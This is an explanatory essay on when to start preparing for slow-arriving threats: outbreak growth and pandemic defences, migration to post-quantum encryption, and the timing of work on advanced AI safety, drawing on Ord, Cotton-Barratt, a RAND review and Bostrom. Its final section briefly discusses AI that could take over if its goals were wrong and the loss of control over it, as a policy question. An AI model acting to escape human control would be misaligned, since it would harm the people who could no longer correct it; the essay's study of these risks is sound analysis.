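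The cost of delay is easier to see in the arithmetic of a growing outbreak. If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

Congo had 282 confirmed Ebola cases at the start of June 2026, according to Press Portal's *CEPI Says Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccines Could Be Trial-Ready in Months* (2026). By 13 September the number had passed 7,200, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Cases grew about 25-fold in 104 days, doubling roughly every 22 days. At this rate, a month's delay makes the outbreak 2.6 times as large, two months 6.6 times and three months 17 times. If cases doubled every ten days, they would grow eightfold in one month and 512-fold in three.

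No outbreak grows like this for long, because frightened people avoid contact and health workers isolate the sick. If cases in Congo had kept doubling every 22 days, the country would have passed 80,000 by the end of November. It had about 12,000, though some cases go uncounted. The formula describes the early phase, when a response can prevent the most growth.

### Defences that must exist before the alert

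Even a 100-day vaccine may be too slow for a pandemic that someone starts on purpose. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that a disease deliberately released in several airports would spread considerably faster than one that begins in a single place. He accepts that developers can design a vaccine within a day of reading a genome, but argues that they cannot test, approve, manufacture and above all distribute it as fast as the disease would spread. He adds that a vaccine may not be possible, as nobody has yet made one that works against HIV.

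His evidence on speed is the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021. The comparison isn't exact, because many people had stopped taking strict precautions by then, and a much deadlier disease would keep more of them at home. On the other hand, omicron spread this fast even though these populations already had vaccines and nobody had seeded it in several cities at once.

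Esvelt therefore wants defences that work against any disease. He considers defences robust if food, water, power, law enforcement and health care continue while people stop the spread. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from major airports every day and look for any sequence that was increasing exponentially. They could find a new disease this way without knowing its sequence in advance, even if nobody had symptoms yet. He estimated that a US system covering all 328 ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year.

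Halving the number of cases needed to detect an outbreak adds one doubling time to the warning. If cases double every ten days, detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 800 adds 30 days. This is far too short to develop a vaccine but long enough to hand out equipment already in a warehouse.

Esvelt estimated that about 10% of Americans do the work that keeps everyone else alive, including health care. He wanted governments to stockpile comfortable respirators with powered air filters for these workers and deliver them within days of an alert. The years of design and manufacture would then come before the warning instead of after it. Nobody had yet developed equipment that met his standard at a reasonable price, though he thought doing so was unlikely to require a fundamental advance. He also proposed better ventilation and germicidal lamps, which reduce infection without anyone having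 to respond to an alert.

### The case for investing in vaccines first

Esvelt still supports building rapid vaccine factories around the world and starting trials as soon as an outbreak begins. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a later paper he co-wrote with Gopal, Bradshaw and others, likewise includes swift medical research alongside protective equipment and healthier buildings. Esvelt objects to the priority given to biomedicine, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the funds that the US government sought under its pandemic preparedness plan.

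Supporters of rapid vaccines think that the emphasis on biomedicine is right. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that Richard Hatchett, who leads CEPI, calls pandemics a security problem and includes deliberately engineered threats among those CEPI is preparing for. CEPI wants $3.6 billion for its work from 2027 to 2031. It cites research, in allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*, that puts average losses from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year. On those figures, the programme would pay for itself by preventing about 0.1% of the expected losses over five years. Protective equipment might also pass this test, so the calculation supports funding vaccines but doesn't show that they are the best investment.

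The record of vaccines is a better argument for them. Watson and colleagues estimated from official death counts that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in the first year of vaccination, whereas nobody has yet shown that Esvelt's respirators could keep a country running through a pandemic. Vaccines also give people a way to return to normal life. Under Esvelt's plan, most people might have to stay at home for months while essential workers supplied them, and if the disease persisted, the people at home would need a way to go out again.

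None of this shows that a vaccine would arrive in time for the attack Esvelt describes, but respirators, ventilation and isolation could allow more time by slowing the spread. An outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold in 100 days. If these measures slowed the doubling to once every 30 days, it would grow only about tenfold.

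## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Delay is riskier with encryption than with vaccination, because a spy can copy an encrypted message today and read it years later, once someone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Such a machine would not threaten humanity's survival, but the deadline for preparing has already moved years closer while people worked to meet it. Here, a society is robust if nobody can use a quantum computer to read data that still needs to be secret, or to forge the digital signatures that working systems rely on.

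### Why quantum computers threaten encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, which is commonly 617 digits (2,048 bits) long. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it.

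In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to work out which two primes were multiplied to make a product. When successive powers of a number are divided by the product, the remainders repeat in a cycle, and the length of that cycle can often be used to find the primes. For example, when the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. The cycle has length four, so the next step is to raise 7 to half of four, which gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 617-digit product, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once, so it can process a vast number of powers in one run and extract the length of the cycle from the result.

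Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. It does not break the symmetric ciphers that computers use once they share a key, so a phone's disk encryption should survive. The replacements for the vulnerable public-key systems, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems for which nobody has found a practical shortcut. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised the first three standards for them in August 2024.

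No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking the encryption keys in use today. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. But attackers can already collect encrypted data and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, which security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later".

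### Mosca's inequality

Suppose an organisation starts replacing its encryption now and finishes in Y years. It sends its last message under the old method just before it finishes. If that message must stay secret for X years, it has to survive until X + Y years from now. If a machine that can read it will exist in Z years, there is a problem when

X + Y > Z

This is Mosca's inequality. In terms of the waiting rule, the point of no return comes X years before a quantum computer can break the encryption, and the whole migration must be finished by then.

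As an invented example, suppose a hospital starts migrating in January 2027, needs eight years to finish, and must keep each medical record secret for 30 years. If the machine arrives in January 2037, X + Y is 38 and Z is only 10. Anyone with the machine could then read every copied record sent between January 2007 and January 2035 while it was still sensitive. Even replacing all the encryption overnight in January 2027 would protect only the records from the last eight of those 28 years, and the hospital would have had to finish by January 2007 to protect them all.

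For a login key that expires after a day, X is almost zero, so the hospital only has to finish migrating before the machine arrives, and it has two years to spare. An attacker who records a login in 2027 and decrypts it in 2037 gets a key that stopped working ten years earlier. If we count Shor's 1994 algorithm as the first signal, the warning time is 43 years for the login key and 13 for the medical record, although the same machine threatens both.

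A change in the forecast matters most to plans that were only just on time. Suppose the machine arrives in 2032 instead. The medical records were already exposed, and the exposed period now starts in 2002. The login keys were safe but no longer are, because the hospital would spend three years using a method that an attacker could break.

An organization that fails Mosca's test still benefits from migrating faster. New encryption can't protect a message that someone has already copied, so every month cut from the migration protects another month of messages. The hospital could also reduce X for some of its data by sending less of it or removing patients' names.

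### Why signatures need a different calculation

A digital signature shows who issued a message, a website's certificate or a software update. It contains no secret for an attacker to store and read later, but someone with a quantum computer could work out the private key behind it and forge new signatures, such as one on a malicious update that millions of devices then install. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* therefore treats forgery as a future threat, but one that engineers must remove before such a computer exists.

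For signatures, the relevant period is how long systems continue to trust an old key. Suppose a manufacturer needs Y years to start building devices with post-quantum keys, and each device trusts its built-in key for V years. The last vulnerable device leaves the factory after Y years and stays in use for V more, so forgers have an opening if

Y + V > Z

If changing the production line takes three years and devices stay in service for 15, the last vulnerable device retires in 2045, eight years after the quantum computer arrives in the first example. This calculation has the same form as Mosca's inequality, except that the owner can still shorten V by scrapping the device early, while nobody can take back a message that a spy has already copied.

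Signatures are harder to migrate in another way. A connection is protected against later decryption as soon as both ends use the new encryption, whereas a device that accepts both old and new signatures is still vulnerable to forged old signatures. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* adds that signing keys last longer than the temporary keys that encrypt traffic and are used in many more places. Signing keys would also be attractive targets while quantum computing time was scarce, because breaking one could compromise every system that relies on it.

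### Falling estimates of the machine needed

When a quantum computer will be able to break encryption depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how fast engineers can build one. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, estimated how many physical qubits a machine made of superconducting circuits would need to break RSA. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered that estimate by computing the powers in the attack approximately instead of exactly and by packing idle qubits more densely.

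Two more papers came out in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computing resources needed to attack elliptic curves. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, proposed a machine made of atoms that can be rearranged during the computation. In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) estimated how much an atomic machine slows down when it is split into linked modules, which may be easier to build than a single huge machine.

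| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | Keys of the sizes in real use | As few as 10,000 | Longer than on superconducting circuits |
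| Xue and Covey, May 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 500,000 | 16% longer than on a single module |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. They assume the same hardware, so the twentyfold fall came entirely from better methods. Gidney saw no way to cut the number another tenfold without changing those assumptions, as the Oratomic design does. Because its atoms can interact at a distance, it needs only three or four physical qubits for each logical one, compared with roughly 1,000 on a superconducting machine, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026). Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but computed with only hundreds, so the machine is further away than the two totals suggest.

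Cloudflare warns against waiting until a quantum computer breaks a small key, because even conservative estimates put a machine that can break current encryption less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring. That would leave very little time for a migration. Some of the warning may also never become public. Babbush and colleagues withheld the design of their attack and published a cryptographic proof that they have it. They still think researchers should publish reliable estimates of the resources an attack needs, so that defenders know how close the threat is. Cloudflare (2026) expects progress to disappear from public view. If researchers also stopped publishing these estimates, defenders would get less warning even if the machine arrived on the same date.

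### A deadline that moved

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, November 2024) set out NIST's draft plan to deprecate the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may use a deprecated method at their own risk, but may not use a disallowed one to protect anything new. NIST kept both dates in the final version of 27 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

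By then, others had moved faster. On 25 March 2026, Google set a 2029 target for its migration, citing progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of what an attack needs. Two weeks later, Cloudflare set the same target. In June, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to protect their most important systems by the end of 2030, or 2031 for digital signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*.

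Consider a company that had planned to finish at the end of 2035. In late March 2026, it had nine and three-quarter years of work left. If it adopted Google's target, it had three and three-quarter years in which to do the same work, so it would have to go 2.6 times as fast. (The urgency ratio of Lenton and colleagues would rise from 1 to 2.6.)

Few migrations have gone that fast. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, past replacements took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full integration into information systems. Counted from August 2024, the same pace would finish this migration between 2034 and 2044. The old date of 2035 was close to the fast end of that range, and 2029 allows about half the time of the fastest case. One precedent is the replacement of SHA-1, a method websites used in their certificates to compute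 short fingerprints of files. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weak. When others broke it in 2017, one in five websites still relied on it, according to AQtive Guard's *a close call lattice cryptography safe for now*, a post by a security vendor. The digital-rights group EFF recalls that shop payment terminals were among the last systems to change.

Much of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. Programmers have to add a new standard to software libraries before manufacturers can put it in products, and customers then have to buy the products and connect them to older equipment. Filippo Valsorda, who works on the cryptography code of the Go programming language, held back post-quantum protection in his file-encryption tool to wait for a standard. Extra programmers would not have shortened the wait, because the standard depended on a working group that took almost two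 years to settle on a label and did not change the design.

### How far the migration has got

The switch to post-quantum encryption has gone best for data in transit. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019, and in 2022 it switched on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves. The share of human traffic using it passed half in October 2025 and 65% by April 2026. By December, 73% of browser connections used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. If these figures measure the same thing, growth has slowed from about three percentage points a month to about one.

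A message can have post-quantum protection between the user's browser and Cloudflare, then lose it between Cloudflare and the origin server, which holds the website's own content. Only 18% of origin servers supported the new methods in December. The certificates that prove a website's identity still used the old signatures. Federal agencies were further behind. Auditors reported in October that the agencies had not prepared adequately and had not yet identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

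### Two readings of 2029

In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda says the March announcements led him to change his advice. He had been drafting an article that told engineers to deploy post-quantum encryption at once but to take their time over signatures, because the new signatures are much larger than the old ones and he wanted to redesign internet protocols around them. That made sense with a deadline of 2035, but with a deadline of 2029 he thinks engineers must put the large signatures into formats built for small ones, even though the result will be awkward. He also expects some hardware to miss the deadline, including the sealed areas of processors in which cloud companies handle private data.

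Valsorda admits that he cannot judge the physics. He argues that engineers should ask whether they are sure the machine will *not* exist in 2030, and he doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1% when specialists are issuing warnings. Gidney had defended NIST's dates on similar grounds in 2025. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030 but did not want security to depend on slow progress.

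In PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines*, Thom Wiggers objects to headlines announcing that a quantum computer able to break encryption will arrive in 2029. He points out that 2029 is Google and Cloudflare's target for finishing their preparations, not a forecast. The two companies can no longer confidently rule out such a machine by then, but they have not said whether they think the chance is 1% or 10%. Wiggers suggests that each organisation choose the date at which the risk exceeds what it is willing to accept. PQShield sells post-quantum products and profits from early migration, so its advice to start now deserves some caution, though its correction of the headlines goes against that interest.

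PQShield is right about what the date means, but this does not weaken Valsorda's case, which does not depend on a quantum computer that can break encryption being likely by then. If a company aims to finish replacing its encryption by the year when it thinks there is a 50% chance that such a computer will exist, it accepts a 50% chance of being late. To make that chance much smaller, it has to finish years earlier, and move its target earlier again when new evidence makes an early machine more likely. The companies that could adopt 2029 as their target had started years before they knew they would need to.

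### The warnings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. An unreleased version of its Claude model had found the attack. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the attack would be far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded it fell far short of breaking either standard. Anthropic still called both standards among the strongest available, but said it had become less confident in the long-term security of the family of methods they belong to.

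The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that the panel still opposed waiting for better replacements, because delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break. Since the older methods are easier to break, signing everything with an old method as well as a new one would provide little protection against this attack. Valsorda had already rejected that safeguard as too slow to deploy.

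Within days, US security agencies issued a different warning. They said on 2 December that confidential findings from leading AI companies might weaken the older, widely used methods. They saw no immediate widespread threat but urged a quick migration. The next day, according to the German financial report *Vertrauliches Briefing sorgt für Aufsehen*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised organisations to assume that RSA and elliptic curves could be affected, citing a briefing he could not yet describe. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break. Cloudflare stands to gain from a faster migration, and its shares rose by as much as 12% that day, but it also moved its own plan for post-quantum certificates from about 2029 to 2027.

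If the warning proves right, Z in Mosca's inequality could be shorter than any forecast of quantum hardware implies, because better mathematics might break the old methods first. Defenders have almost no control over when that happens, but they can shorten Y for the next replacement by building systems whose algorithms can be changed without rebuilding everything around them, which engineers call crypto-agility. Yaroslav Rosomakho, chief scientist at the security company Zscaler, would judge an organisation's readiness by how quickly it can respond when the recommended algorithms change.

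## When to start preparing if the arrival date of AI is unknown

A company replacing its encryption can choose a target year and count back from it, but people preparing for AI far more capable than themselves can't, because credible forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the next century. Nobody knows how long a society would take to become robust, meaning able to develop and use such AI without permanently losing control of it. Because every duration is uncertain, people can't use the waiting rule to determine whether it is safe to wait, but they can use the same reasoning to estimate how much harm another year's delay would do.

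### The cost of starting a year later

Suppose preparation takes eight years. If work starts in January 2027, society is robust from January 2035. If it starts a year later, society is robust from January 2036. The delay matters only if the point of no return falls in 2035, because both plans are too late for an earlier date and in time for a later one. Let q be the probability that it falls in 2035.

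Even then, a warning might rescue the later plan. It could arrive during the year of waiting, so that people start before the year is over, or it could arrive afterwards and persuade them to work fast enough to make up the lost time. Call s the probability that the warning is too short for either. If preparation would avert a loss of D, the expected cost of a year's delay is q × s × D. With c for what a year's waiting saves, it is better to start now if

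q × s × D > c

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 3%, the loss is 100 and the saving from delay is 1. Delaying a programme that costs 20 would save that much if the money earned 5% in the meantime. If s is 0.5, the expected loss from delay is 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5, so society should start. If s is 0.1, the expected loss is only 0.3, so it should wait. The two options break even when s is one in three. People who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree about when to start preparing if their estimates of s differ, and s depends mainly on how fast takeoff is and how visible the danger is beforehand.

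D counts only the loss that preparation would prevent. If the work had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, D would be 25, and the loss from delay would be less than 0.4 even if s were 0.5. Anyone who argues for starting early because the catastrophe would be large also has to show that early work would help.

A programme can usually begin in stages. Suppose the first step costs 1 and the remaining steps cost 19. Postponing the first step saves only 0.05 a year but delays the rest. Taking it can make sense even when s appears to be 0.1, because next year's evidence may raise s, and the programme can then finish on the original schedule only if society has already taken the first step. By the same reasoning, engineers could have begun designing a spacecraft for asteroid 2024 YR4 long before anyone had to decide on a launch.

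### What the forecasts say about q

Forecasts of AI's arrival differ partly because they describe different events. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collects several. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. He gave the same median in a July interview with Robert Wiblin (2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045.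 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Most timelines have shortened over the past five years. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update.

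Under a given forecast, q depends on when a project would finish. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, assigns a 28% chance to AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, which ends in January 2033, and 13% to the one after. If the probability is spread evenly within each term, it is about 9% a year from 2029 to 2032 and 3% a year from 2033 to 2036. Delaying a five-year programme from January 2027 to January 2028 leaves 2032 uncovered, so its q is 9%. For the eight-year programme, q is 3%. With the same loss and saving as before, delaying the five-year programme increases the expected loss by 4.4 if s is 0.5 and by 0.9 if s is 0.1. The second figure is only just below the saving, so there is almost enough reason to start even when ample warning is likely.

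Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI of the kind he describes will arrive within five years, which averages 4% a year. These values of q all assume that the point of no return comes when the AI arrives. If it comes several years earlier, as Kokotajlo thinks it might, the most dangerous years are closer, and delaying a quick project loses more than delaying a slow one.

### Which work gains from an early start

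Waiting has benefits besides earning interest. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked why an hour of work on existential risk might be worth much more in one decade than in another. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was more serious, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. She could have chosen better if she had waited until the threat was closer. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

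Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting, which means correcting the direction of a group that is heading the wrong way, helps more the earlier it happens. Training and better organisation, which Ord calls self-improvement, bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. Growth can help even more. Ord estimated that money invested at a few per cent a year could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and growing too fast can change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

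Ord's remaining reason for starting early was serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, which can hold up research as it held up the vaccine trials of 2020. If a safety problem takes ten successive discoveries and each takes at least 18 months, the work lasts at least 15 years whether 50 people or 5,000 do it, so funding that arrives five years before the deadline is too late. Ord was less certain of this reason than of anything else on his list, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. The history of encryption suggests much longer delays when thousands of organisations have to change, but that is evidence about putting a solution into use, and Ord was mostly concerned with finding one.

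Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the subject or help with fundraising. His advice relied on a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That decade ended around 2024, and Ord's current median is about 11 years away. One reason to postpone direct research was that distant threats are hard to see clearly, and this reason weakens as the threat gets closer.

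### Early arrival is less likely but more neglected

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) added a reason for doing some direct research early. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on its safety can help, whereas a late arrival would give many people in a richer world decades to work on it. An early arrival might therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify.

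Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, so by 2035. In L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value v of one more unit of work on either is the probability p that the scenario happens times the probability m that the extra unit solves the problem:

v = p × m

To estimate m, he assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance of each. Raising the total from 10 to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and takes 90 researcher-years. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds the same 25 points but takes 900. Each extra year of work is worth a tenth as much in the second range, so its value falls in proportion to r, the total amount of work the problem will have received by the deadline.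 Cotton-Barratt also included n, the usefulness of today's work given how little people can see of the problem yet. The comparison then becomes

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate each ratio and used the medians. By these estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work was 1.5 times as useful for early arrival as for late arrival, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival.

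This assumes that today's work has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem attracts more work and grows exponentially. An addition of 1% to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that is. With difficulty this uncertain, 1% more work adds the same chance of success to a large total as to a small one, so the years remaining no longer matter. Only the work already done, h, matters, because a given effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

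v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work relevant to a late arrival as to an early one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at an early one.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late: p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
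| Usefulness of today's work, early to late: n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early: r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early: h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

These figures are based on very few opinions, all from one institute. The estimates of total work alone differ by a factor of 20. With the other inputs at their medians, the 3.3 becomes about 0.5 under the lowest estimate and 9.9 under the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. His main conclusion from the models was that neither scenario was so much more valuable that people could ignore the other, though he thought the models weakly favoured more work on an early arrival. He also suspected that people avoided such work because they would probably look foolish afterwards. If the chance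 of an early arrival is 1%, 99 out of 100 people who do this work will seem to have wasted 20 years.

The probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. Kokotajlo's distribution puts about 70% on the years before 2035, which makes an early arrival at least 2.3 times as likely as a late one. If the other medians were unchanged, both models would strongly favour preparing for an early arrival, but those medians have surely changed too. The growth model would still favour preparing for a late arrival if people had already done more than 2.3 times as much work on an early arrival as on a late one. This is possible, because Ord thinks AI safety professionals already hedge heavily against an early date and may even be betting on one.

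The answer also depends on whether someone is contributing money or labor, because a donor can invest money to spend later but a researcher can't save this year's hours. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation and there is a 4% chance each year that AI arrives. After ten years, each dollar has grown to $1.63, but there is only a 66% chance that it can still be used before AI arrives. Its expected value is $1.08, slightly better than spending the dollar now. If the annual chance is 10%, the expected value drops to 57 cents. This calculation leaves out that early money may achieve more because few others are funding the work. Ord thinks this effect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

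The value of averting a catastrophe also depends on what happens afterward. If AI arrived later, under wiser governments, and the future they built was worth 25% more, work aimed at an early arrival would have to reduce the risk by 25% more to be as valuable as work aimed at a later one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this difference, and governments might equally be worse by then.

### Acting on a broad forecast

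In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for the whole range of possible arrival dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He expects that when experts tell ministers how uncertain the date is, ministers will wrongly treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares them to officials in a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or might not erupt for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it has time to finish them.

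Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, since he thinks it probably won't until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses are left. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that s is high. He argues less for this claim than for his forecast, and someone who expects a slow takeoff with obvious warning signs could accept all his dates and still prefer to delay the more expensive preparations.

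Slow projects can also be worthwhile when the range of possible dates is wide. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. On his forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. The leading AI companies and attitudes to regulation may be different by 2035, so he is wary of plans that depend on who holds power now. He suggests that different people specialise in different dates, so that together they cover the range.

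Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, examine the common argument for acting early that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have no safeguards, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has paid early for technical staff and for ways of testing and monitoring AI, all of which it could use anyway.

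The review also gives arguments against preparing early. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, restrict defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. The argument that acting too late does more harm than acting too early can also justify almost any precaution, since a large enough catastrophe outweighs any budget.

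The formula puts some limit on that last problem. In the illustration, the loss is 100 times the saving, and waiting is still better when s is 0.1. The formula also explains why the review recommends technical expertise, independent testing and international forums whatever the timeline. If a government needs these things anyway, waiting a year saves little or nothing, so even a small q is enough to justify starting now. Strict rules that would be harmful if AI came late have a much larger c, so the case for them depends far more on the forecast.

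Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures assume the shorter plausible timelines and respond to AI's demonstrated capabilities before companies release it. Governments could wait to see effects on jobs before deciding on help for workers, but they would need to put the necessary laws and administration in place beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years.

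### Delaying AI to gain time

Unlike an asteroid, AI is built by people, who could delay it to give safety work more time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long a delay would be worth it for people alive today. He starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might cure. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

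In his simplest case, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

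That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. At a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of a launch is 50%, half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so another year of research has to cut the risk by about 1.2 percentage points to justify the wait. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year cuts the risk by five points, which is more than enough. The yearly cuts then shrink, and on Bostrom's life expectancies it is best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. If research removed 60% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be only about three years, because most of the risk would be gone by then. If it removed 1% a year, it would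 be best to launch immediately.

Bostrom finds that giving less weight to distant years of life makes waiting more attractive, while a better quality of life after success usually makes it less attractive. Old and ill people have more reason than the young to want an early launch. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use its help. He also models safety tests, which let developers launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

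A pause in AI development requires someone with the power to impose it and competitors who can't overtake them. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push development into secret military projects. Computers and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively once it ended.

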